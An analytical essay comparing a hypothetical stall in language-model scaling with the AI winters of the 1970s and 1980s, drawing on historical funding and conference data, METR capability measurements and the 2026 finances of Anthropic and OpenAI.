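# Would a stall in language-model scaling resemble the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s?

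## What an AI winter is and what a scaling stall would be

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall well below their earlier peak. By the usual account there have been two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, and both followed promises that researchers could not keep. The AI industry of 2026 depends on language models, which companies have improved largely by using more computing power. In a scaling stall, more computing power would stop producing better models. Would another winter follow, or would the setback be shallower and shorter?

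### Language models and scaling

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do "agents", which write software or operate a web browser by writing instructions that a computer carries out. A model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine which continuation it predicts.

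A computer sets these numbers during training. It feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the word that followed, and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more likely. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training requires a large expense before the model has any customers, and inference adds a small cost with each use. A company can therefore stop training new models and continue selling inference from the old ones.

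Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters in training, and more computation when they answer (for instance by letting the model write out a long line of reasoning first). Researchers have found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows, roughly

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where C is the computation, L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the removable error, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again. Gains on this curve last as long as somebody pays for the next multiple.

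A scaling stall is a hypothetical period in which more computation and data no longer make models substantially more capable. It could happen even if prediction error kept falling along the scaling curve, because further reductions might not help with any useful task. Developers might also run short of fresh text, or of problems with checkable answers. If a new method took over just as scaling failed, few people outside the laboratories would notice the stall. The case worth examining is a stall in which nothing takes over for a long while and models stay about as good as they are.

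### The 1984 warning

People in AI were talking about an "AI winter" before the one that began in the late 1980s. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body in the United States, held a panel on "the dark ages of AI" at its annual meeting. Companies were then rushing to sell expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules from human specialists. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the panellists' remarks.

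Drew McDermott of Yale University opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its self-driving vehicles do not work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build a new kind of computer, goes nowhere. Every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because they can no longer get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some colleagues were already calling this the "AI Winter", a name that echoed nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought even a milder version unlikely. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, holds that by the end of the decade the scenario was unfolding much as McDermott had described.

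In the meeting's printed discussion, Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about big business. Firms such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups and filling many of them with people who had barely studied the subject. He feared that the groups would disappoint, that company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and that the government money that paid for the science would disappear. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". The discussion does not contain the four-step chain reaction that a popular retelling attributes to Schank and others at the meeting, in which researchers turn pessimistic, then the press does, then funders make severe cuts, and then serious research ends.

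Other panellists doubted that disappointment would spread that far. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built R1, the best-known expert system in commercial use, said buyers might be too hopeful about what the programs could do, how easy they were to build, how often projects would succeed and how few mistakes the finished systems would make. He argued that in each case buyers would end up better informed rather than hostile, as long as a fair share of the systems proved helpful. Ron Ohlander, of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, expected a "shakeout" among the companies while government funding held steady or grew. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

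The optimists were wrong about the 1980s. According to Communications of the ACM, most firms could not make expert systems pay, and DARPA quietly dropped Strategic Computing in favour of other kinds of computer research. John McDermott's argument depended on enough of the systems being useful, and too few were. Whether a stall in language-model scaling would repeat the 1980s or be milder depends largely on whether enough language-model systems are useful. The popular four-step account of an AI winter omits this condition, because it treats gloom as enough to end the funding whether or not the products work.

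### A stall, a crash and a halt

People who predict the end of the AI boom often confuse three events that have different causes. In a scaling stall, training models with more computation no longer makes them much better. A crash is a sharp fall in AI share prices or investment. A legal halt is a government ban on training models beyond some size or level of ability.

A stall would not necessarily cause a crash, at least not immediately. Companies would keep earning money from existing models, and laboratories have no reason to publicize disappointing training runs, so investors might learn of the stall late. Some companies might even look financially healthier for a while if they no longer had to pay for a larger model every year.

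A crash can also happen without a stall. Share prices reflect expected profits, and profits can fall short because interest rates rise, companies build too many data centres, or rivals undercut one another while all their models keep improving. Public funding can also fall for reasons other than poor technical results. Speech recognition was progressing well under Strategic Computing when the programme shrank, which Communications of the ACM attributes partly to the general budget cuts of the Reagan years.

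A legal halt would most likely come because progress looked too fast, which is close to the opposite of a stall. Mowshowitz (2026) raises the option of stopping the laboratories for this reason in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Such a halt could leave sales of existing models untouched, and investors might not mind much.

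One of these events can still set off another. If a crash left the laboratories unable to afford larger training runs, models would stop improving. From outside this would look like a stall, but nobody would have learned whether scaling still worked. Progress resumes after a crash when the money returns, and after a halt when the law changes. After a true stall, it resumes only when somebody finds a better method, and no one can say beforehand how long that will take.

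### Depth and length

Four quantities describe how bad a setback is: money, people, capability in use and the rate of new progress. Money covers research grants, private investment and capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. People means those who work on AI, especially researchers. Capability in use is what AI systems can do for the people who use them.

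Progress, money, interest and the supply of researchers do not have to fall together. By Schank's account, an official at the Pentagon's research agency complained in 1984 of having more money than there were researchers to spend it on. The dark age Schank had in mind was a shortage of people at the height of a boom, as scientists left research for start-ups and contract work. A scaling stall is by definition a collapse in the rate of progress, whereas a winter is a collapse in money and interest. So whether a stall would resemble the earlier winters depends on how far it would reduce money and interest, and for how long.

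Depth is how far a quantity falls from its peak, and length is how long it takes to return to that peak. Suppose a field receives $10 billion a year at its peak. A drop to $8 billion that lasts twelve years before funding fully recovers is shallow but long, while a drop to $3 billion that lasts three years is deep but short. The field loses $24 billion in total from the shallow drop and $21 billion from the deep one. These totals don't capture all the damage, because a laboratory that loses 70% of its budget may close, and its staff may not come back when the money does.

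The depth of a downturn also depends on how fast the field grew beforehand. One scenario Ohlander put to the 1984 panel was a return to the state of affairs "four or five years ago". In a field whose funding had quadrupled in the meantime, that would be a 75% cut.

### No stall in December 2026

No scaling stall is under way. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in effect

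P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. A task of length h is one the model should complete half the time. The figure is a measure of difficulty and does not give the time for which a model can work unattended. The people METR times also come to each task cold, like a new hire, so someone who knew the project would often be faster.

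When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in some twenty months. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but no plausible correction would turn the increase into a plateau.

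Statisticians have criticised the exact numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and showed that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, which is what matters for the question of a stall, shifted by less than 10% in every variation.

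A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. These figures count against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but they don't show that progress has stopped.

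Models are also weak at judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. For this reason, a stall might well come early in work that is hard to score and late, or never, in code.

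METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November, also offers some direct evidence on diminishing returns. According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, as the report discloses, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

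None of this can rule out a stall in 2027 or 2030. Growth that will later level off looks exponential at first, and METR warns that when a levelling curve is fitted to such data, small changes in the numbers produce wildly different ceilings. Commentators have announced a stall before and models have kept improving, but those mistakes are little evidence about the ceiling. The stall is a hypothesis here, and it would be fairly easy to recognise. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Scaling would have stalled if the laboratories kept adding computation for a year or two and the horizon stayed near 27 hours on tasks long enough to measure it.

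## How deep and how long the earlier winters were

Writers who invoke the AI winters seldom give figures for them. The usual dates are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, as in an older version of Wikipedia's *AI winter*. Senator (2026) gives nearly the same dates in *Implications for AI Research*, with the first winter running from the mid-1970s through 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The evidence for the second winter is fairly good, but the evidence for the first is thin, and at least one historian denies that there was a winter in the 1970s.

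### The cuts of 1966 to 1973

Accounts of the first winter usually start with machine translation. In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess progress in processing human languages by computer. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored it. Its 1966 report harshly criticized machine translation and recommended basic research on language instead. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation by Wikipedia's count, but after the report American funding for it dried up. The report did not affect the rest of AI, which was then better funded than ever before.

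In November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. (Some histories date the law to 1973, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) cites the statute itself.) Many Americans thought during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university science. The amendment was not about AI, but it mattered to the field because the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined.

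The amendment changed the purpose of this money more than the amount. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, had given AI its own line in the budget, which brought more reporting and more scrutiny from superiors. He and his successors also had to justify each programme by its immediate military use. Researchers felt constrained, and according to the National Research Council they partly were. But the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much".

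Britain made the harshest cut, ending government support for AI in most of its universities after a review by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of British university science, commissioned the review in 1972 and published it in 1973. Lighthill sorted the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted largely of building robots. He approved of the first two and judged the bridge a failure. His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at every step has a hundred possible two-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans, so a method that works on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one.

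The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Accounts differ on whether the report did much damage abroad. The National Research Council credits it with prompting the Pentagon to convene its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a defined mission. But Saul Amarel, a leader of the field in America, maintained that the report "didn't affect this country".

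American researchers in robotics and speech lost the most. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had committed itself heavily to robotics, and the shift at DARPA hurt it. In speech, Roberts had promised $3 million a year for five years from 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and he intended a second five years to follow. By the end of the first five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY had come close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed beforehand how to run the tests, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without the second five years and did not fund large-scale speech research again until 1984. The cut to speech research was therefore nearly total and lasted about eight years, although IBM and other companies continued with their own money.

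### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh thinks these episodes do not add up to a winter. His main evidence, in Communications of the ACM, is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 23% a year over those five years, compared with roughly 19% a year over the previous four. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

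He also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how common a phrase is in a large collection of printed English. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories call a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. Other evidence suggests that interest in the field was growing in the late 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for its international conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national society, the AAAI, in 1979.

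SIGART's membership figures measure interest in AI but don't measure funding. Joining cost little and brought a newsletter, so people could join even while nearby laboratories were losing contracts. Haigh has no funding series for the 1970s, and the tables in the National Research Council's history begin in 1984. Whether total American AI funding fell in the 1970s, and by how much, is therefore unknown.

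The accounts from the elite laboratories are right, but they come from few places. SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites with large efforts, many sites with small ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. DARPA gave its big contracts only to the visible sites. Their researchers and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the bad years at those sites came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field. The cuts forced Peter Hart of SRI, for example, to change his subject, though he stayed in AI. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Hart made his name with an expert system for geologists after the money for SRI's robot ran out.

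The council's chapter draws on interviews with leaders of the AI centres, who had every reason to remember lost contracts. Yet it reports that the three largest American centres lost little, and that the turn toward applied work led to more money for AI by the 1980s. On this evidence Haigh is right about the United States, where robotics and speech had a bad decade while the field around them grew. Britain came closer to a real winter, at least in funding, and the state returned as a large funder only in the 1980s, with its Alvey programme. An argument from "two AI winters" to a third therefore rests on one well-documented case and one doubtful one.

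### What happened after 1986

Nobody disputes the second winter. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, a report in the society's AI Magazine, describes the peak in 1986, when about 5,100 people attended the meeting and 110 exhibitors filled 80,000 square feet. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the expensive workstations built for AI programming, collapsed. At the end of that year DARPA gave up the self-driving vehicle, the flagship of its Strategic Computing programme. According to Wikipedia's chronology, the programme cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, expert systems slowly reached bottom in 1993, and Japan's Fifth Generation project quietly dropped its original goals during the 1990s.

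So the commercial market fell first, and government funding fell later. The National Research Council figures below show federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Basic research, DARPA | Basic research, other agencies | Applied research, all agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 61.5 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 29 | 94 | 157.1 |
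| 1986 | 41 | 40.5 | 170.5 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 41.5 | 171.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 50 | 188 | 274 |

Funding more than doubled between 1984 and 1986, then grew by 9% in total over the next two years, hardly more than inflation. DARPA cut its basic AI research funding by 18% in 1988, but other agencies added slightly more than DARPA cut. Total funding was still at its highest in the year when Strategic Computing is supposed to have stopped new spending on AI, presumably because payments continued on existing contracts.

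The series ends there, as the winter begins, so it shows neither a peak nor a low point. For later years, the council gives only DARPA's information sciences budget, which covered the agency's basic AI research along with some work on microelectronics and on how people use computers. That budget fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37%, or about 45% after inflation. DARPA also funded applied AI through other programmes, one of which received roughly $60 million in 1995, so these figures don't show how much of the 1988 total survived. They do show that cuts continued into the mid-1990s, years after the companies had failed.

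Federal funding grew so fast during the boom that a 61% cut from its 1988 total would only have returned it to its 1984 level.

### Attendance and mentions in print

Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of what became of 914 AI companies, reports that attendance at AAAI's annual meeting fell 74% around the second winter, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The 1986 figure is within 5% of the one in AI Magazine. Huxiu is the only source for the 1993 figure, but it is consistent with AAAI's council minutes from about that year, which report that income from exhibits had "plummeted" since 1992 because industry had turned to other things, that magazine advertising had also suffered, and that membership had been declining for two years.

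Much of that 74% drop was salespeople and their customers, because the meeting had become a trade show. Buchanan, who kept the society's accounts from 1986 to 1992, recalled in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the expert-systems boom had swelled attendance and brought in substantial income from exhibitors and advertisers. When the vendors stopped coming, attendance would have fallen sharply even if every researcher had kept attending, so the number of working scientists surely fell by less than three quarters.

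AAAI's attendance is also a poor measure of long-term trends, since the society skipped its meeting in years when the international conference, IJCAI, came to North America. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, uses combined attendance at AI conferences, which dropped sharply from a peak in 1986, reached bottom around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s. Combined totals have flaws too. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* charts large conferences from 1984 on, but IJCAI met only every other year until 2014, and the chart fills each gap with the average of the meetings on either side, which blurs the exact year of a peak or a low. It also includes only conferences that had more than 3,000 visitors in 2019, so it leaves out any that had shrunk below that size.

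By the time total attendance at AI conferences had returned to its peak, about a dozen specialised conferences had replaced the two general ones, according to Communications of the ACM. IJCAI drew about 5,100 people in 1987 and 3,015 in 2019, or 41% fewer, though by then it was held every year, which spreads visitors over more meetings. NeurIPS, which began in 1987 and specialises in neural networks, drew 13,500 people in 2019.

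Printed mentions of AI fell for longer than attendance did. By 2010, according to Communications of the ACM, English texts referred to artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. The phrase "expert systems", which was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, declined faster. But these counts leave out work done under other names. Programmers in the 1990s kept automating processes with hand-written rules and called it business logic. Neural network researchers preferred the term "machine learning", partly because AI had a bad reputation. In 2009, while printed mentions of AI were still declining, Geoffrey Hinton and two students needed only months at Microsoft to match a speech recognition system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

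Some measures show no winter. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related American patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although changes in what the patent office would accept probably explain part of the rise. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other areas in large numbers. Research grants did become harder to get, which mainly hurt graduate students and researchers who had just finished their doctorates.

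The Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is a poor measure of the winters. People also sometimes cite it because no AI researcher won it between 1995 and 2010, but none won it from 1976 to 1993 either, and that period includes the whole boom of the 1980s.

### Why the second winter has several end dates

Sources agree within a year or two on when the second winter began, but their end dates differ by almost two decades, mostly because they look at different things. The older Wikipedia chronology ends the winter in 1993, when the expert-system business hit bottom. Other popular chronologies end it in 2000, which fits the low point of conference attendance. Haigh describes a "two-decade slump", which fits the time attendance took to return to its old peak.

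| Measure | Peak | Low | Known fall | Back at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at AAAI's own meeting (Huxiu) | 1986 | 1993 or later | 74% by 1993 | no figure |
| Attendance at AI conferences combined (Communications of the ACM) | 1986 | about 1999 | no figure | early 2010s |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in print (Communications of the ACM) | late 1980s | 2010 or later | over two thirds by 2010 | after 2010 |
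| DARPA's information sciences budget (National Research Council) | 1991 or earlier | 1996 or later | 37% by 1996 | no figure |

The length of a winter also depends on how its end is defined. Chronologies that end in 1993 or 2000 mark when things stopped getting worse. Here, length means the time until a quantity returns to its peak. Measured this way by conference attendance, the second winter lasted about 25 years, 13 of which were years of decline. People who lived through it did not feel that it had ended in 1993 either. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, remembers 1993 to 1995 as years of "continuing concern" about a winter.

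Twenty-five years is a pessimistic estimate of the winter's length, because 1986 was a bubble year and even a healthy field might have taken a long time to draw such crowds again. Seven years is too short, because research budgets were still shrinking at the end of that period. Researchers' own prospects probably recovered sometime after the mid-1990s, but this is a guess because there is no continuous record of AI grants across the period. Someone who expects a new winter to be "like the last one" could mean seven years or twenty-five, and the difference would matter a great deal to a laboratory with salaries to pay.

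### What made the field vulnerable

Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives three reasons why AI depended so heavily on the moods of government agencies. The early work took place in a few well-connected laboratories, it needed large and expensive computers, and for several decades it produced hardly anything with clear commercial potential. He thinks the third reason may have mattered most, because a saleable product would have attracted other sponsors. Without one, researchers had to keep persuading the same few officials that spectacular success was close.

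In the 1960s, ARPA funded groups it knew, without formal competition and without asking for specific results. This was comfortable while it lasted, but a laboratory funded this way had no other sponsor and could not afford the machines on its own, so losing one official's confidence could stop the work altogether. Even at the height of the boom, there were few sponsors. In 1988, DARPA alone supplied $187 million of the $274 million that the federal government spent on AI research, or 68%, according to the National Research Council.

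Haigh's third reason needs some adjusting for the 1980s, because AI had a commercial side by then. But the new industry depended on DARPA more than it appeared to. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had drawn much corporate and venture money into AI, and the council describes the market for Lisp machines as clearly tied to the programme. A company that sold workstations to laboratories on DARPA contracts depended indirectly on DARPA's money. When both the programme and the products disappointed, private money gave researchers little protection.

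A later comparison in Communications of the ACM describes the AI of the last century as mostly academic, government funded and rarely applied outside the laboratory, and the AI of this century as mostly commercial, investor funded and widely applied on the platforms of big technology companies. It lists the need for the fastest computers under both.

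## Product revenue and how much research it could pay for

AI also had paying customers in the 1980s. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, or roughly $3 billion in 2026 dollars. That was more than six times federal spending on AI research that year. Large companies such as IBM, General Motors and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) did much of the work themselves, building systems for their own use, so software vendors received only part of the money. The industry still collapsed within a few years. Revenue protects research only if customers keep paying when models stop improving, and if they pay more than it costs to serve them.

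### Why the expert-system vendors failed

The best-known vendors, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group, sold consulting and "shells". A shell was an expert system without its rules. It could combine rules and draw conclusions from them, but the customer had to supply them. Producing the rules was the expensive part, because somebody had to interview specialists, write down what they knew in a form the program could use, then test and correct it. According to Senator, customers wanted products that already contained the knowledge of their trade, and shells never became a viable business.

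Rules also needed constant upkeep. John McDermott's program R1, which DEC used under the name XCON, worked out the configuration of each computer a customer ordered. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC credited XCON and a related system with savings of more than $40 million a year. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each of them cost $100,000 a year (a guess), the total was about $6 million, which DEC could easily afford. A company that stood to save $2 million could not afford even half as many staff. The boom had also made such specialists scarce and expensive, and most companies never developed the skills to use the software well.

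The vendors took a long time to disappear. The British firm Logica bought the Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference found a buyer in 1999, Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, so the technique stayed in use, but other companies earned the money from it. Similarly, if scaling stalls and every lab's models are about equally good, people could use more AI each year while the frontier lab that developed it earns less.

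Language models avoid the main weakness of expert-system shells. A model has already learned a lot from text, so a customer can use it on the first day without interviewing experts. Connecting it to a company's databases and procedures still costs money, but nobody has to rewrite the model whenever the product catalogue changes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned for services it delivered in a given period. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is sales over a short recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. The two differ a great deal for a fast-growing company. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025 and its recognised revenue for the whole year as $4.6 billion. Sacra estimates that the annualised figure had reached $80 billion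 by the end of October 2026. Anthropic will earn that much in a year only if sales stay at or above October's level, and a stall would put that in doubt.

Recognised figures are now available because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results. The table gives figures for the first three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars, as reported by Sacra and in Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). The column of other costs is what remains.

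| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 7.7 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, thirteen times as much as a year earlier. In 2023 it had earned $41 million, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss to two expenses, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and had booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching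 employees' donations to charity.

Newspapers gave more space to Anthropic's far larger net loss, $104 billion over the nine months. About $94 billion of that came from a rise in the value of shares that investors will receive in return for money they had lent the company. Accounting rules count this rise as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The operating result excludes it, and so better shows whether revenue from customers covers the costs.

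OpenAI is still private, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times confirmed them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Huxiu's *互联网与AI热潮* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, gives the same revenue and loss, and reports that revenue grew 253% in 2025 and that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development. The figures for 2026 are only estimates. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. Sacra estimated Anthropic's at $65 billion that month, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI.

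Some of this money circulates among AI companies before any final user pays. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each or how much it pays them. Most buyers on these marketplaces are presumably ordinary businesses. In June Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that Anthropic's revenue looks larger relative to its rivals' because Anthropic counts sales gross. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace that keeps $20, gross accounting records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while net accounting records $80 of revenue. The operating result is the same, so the choice doesn't affect how much a lab can spend on research.

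Sales to other AI start-ups are a bigger worry. A start-up that sells a coding or legal assistant may buy its answers from Anthropic partly with venture capital, and those purchases would shrink if investors lost interest. The published breakdowns sort Anthropic's customers only by size and sales channel, so they don't show how much revenue comes from AI start-ups. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it would have to give up that revenue to enforce them.

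### What customers leave for research

If investors stop paying, a lab can spend on research only what its customers leave over:

research = revenue − inference − overheads

Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab has revenue of 100. It spends 45 on inference, 15 on overheads such as sales and administration, and 90 on research, which includes training new models. Investors cover the 50 by which its costs of 150 exceed its revenue. If they stop, research has to fall from 90 to 40, a cut of 56%. Suppose competition then lowers prices while customers buy the same amount as before. A 40% price cut would reduce revenue to 60, which covers inference and overheads but leaves nothing for research. A 50% cut would reduce revenue to 50, and the lab would lose money even if it did no research.

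Customers would probably buy more at lower prices, and inference would probably get cheaper too. The table works through these cases.

| After investors stop | Revenue | Inference | Overheads | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices unchanged | 100 | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| Prices halve | 50 | 45 | 15 | −10 |
| Prices halve, volume doubles | 100 | 90 | 15 | −5 |
| Prices and unit costs halve | 50 | 22.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
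| Prices and unit costs halve, volume doubles | 100 | 45 | 15 | 40 |

If the price halves, selling more does little by itself to restore the research budget. The lab keeps 5 of every 50 it takes in, so doubling its sales adds only another 5. The budget recovers fully only if the cost of serving each request also halves and customers buy twice as much.

OpenAI was in a worse position in 2025 than the lab in the example. Its costs other than research came to about $14.8 billion, $1.7 billion more than revenue, so it could not have paid for any research without investors. Scaled to a revenue of 100, it spent 147 on research and 113 on everything else. OpenAI could have trimmed those other costs, which presumably include serving many people who pay nothing, and its revenue has grown a lot since. Even in 2025, revenue came close to covering the costs other than research. If OpenAI had ended all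 research, its operating loss would have shrunk from $20.9 billion to under $2 billion, and a modest price rise or some cost-cutting could have eliminated the rest.

In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, by contrast, revenue over the nine months covered 96% of operating costs, including research, and all of them if the charge for donations is excluded. Customers were therefore paying for roughly all of Anthropic's research, while investors' money was going into reserves and growth. In the 1980s, no AI company could have financed a leading research programme from sales.

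The effect of halved prices on Anthropic's research is harder to work out. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the company gives no sales volume, revenue or cost per token, the fragment of text it uses to bill most usage-based sales. Its figure for compute and infrastructure covers more than serving customers, so outsiders cannot separate spending on inference from spending on research. By a rough calculation, halving prices at the same volume would have reduced third-quarter revenue to $8.5 billion, less than the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure alone. The company would have had to cut computing as well as staff, and research computing would have been the obvious place to start.

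Such cuts take time to save money. Anthropic typically signs contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases aircraft and starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it can fill the seats. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would still owe rent on the chips this freed, though it could offset the rent by finding customers for them. According to Sacra, payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, nearly all for computing. Third-quarter revenue, sustained for a year, would be $67.8 billion. If a stall froze sales at that level, the contracts would take all of it, and Anthropic would have to pay its staff from its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Those reserves, which are also investors' money, would last for a while.

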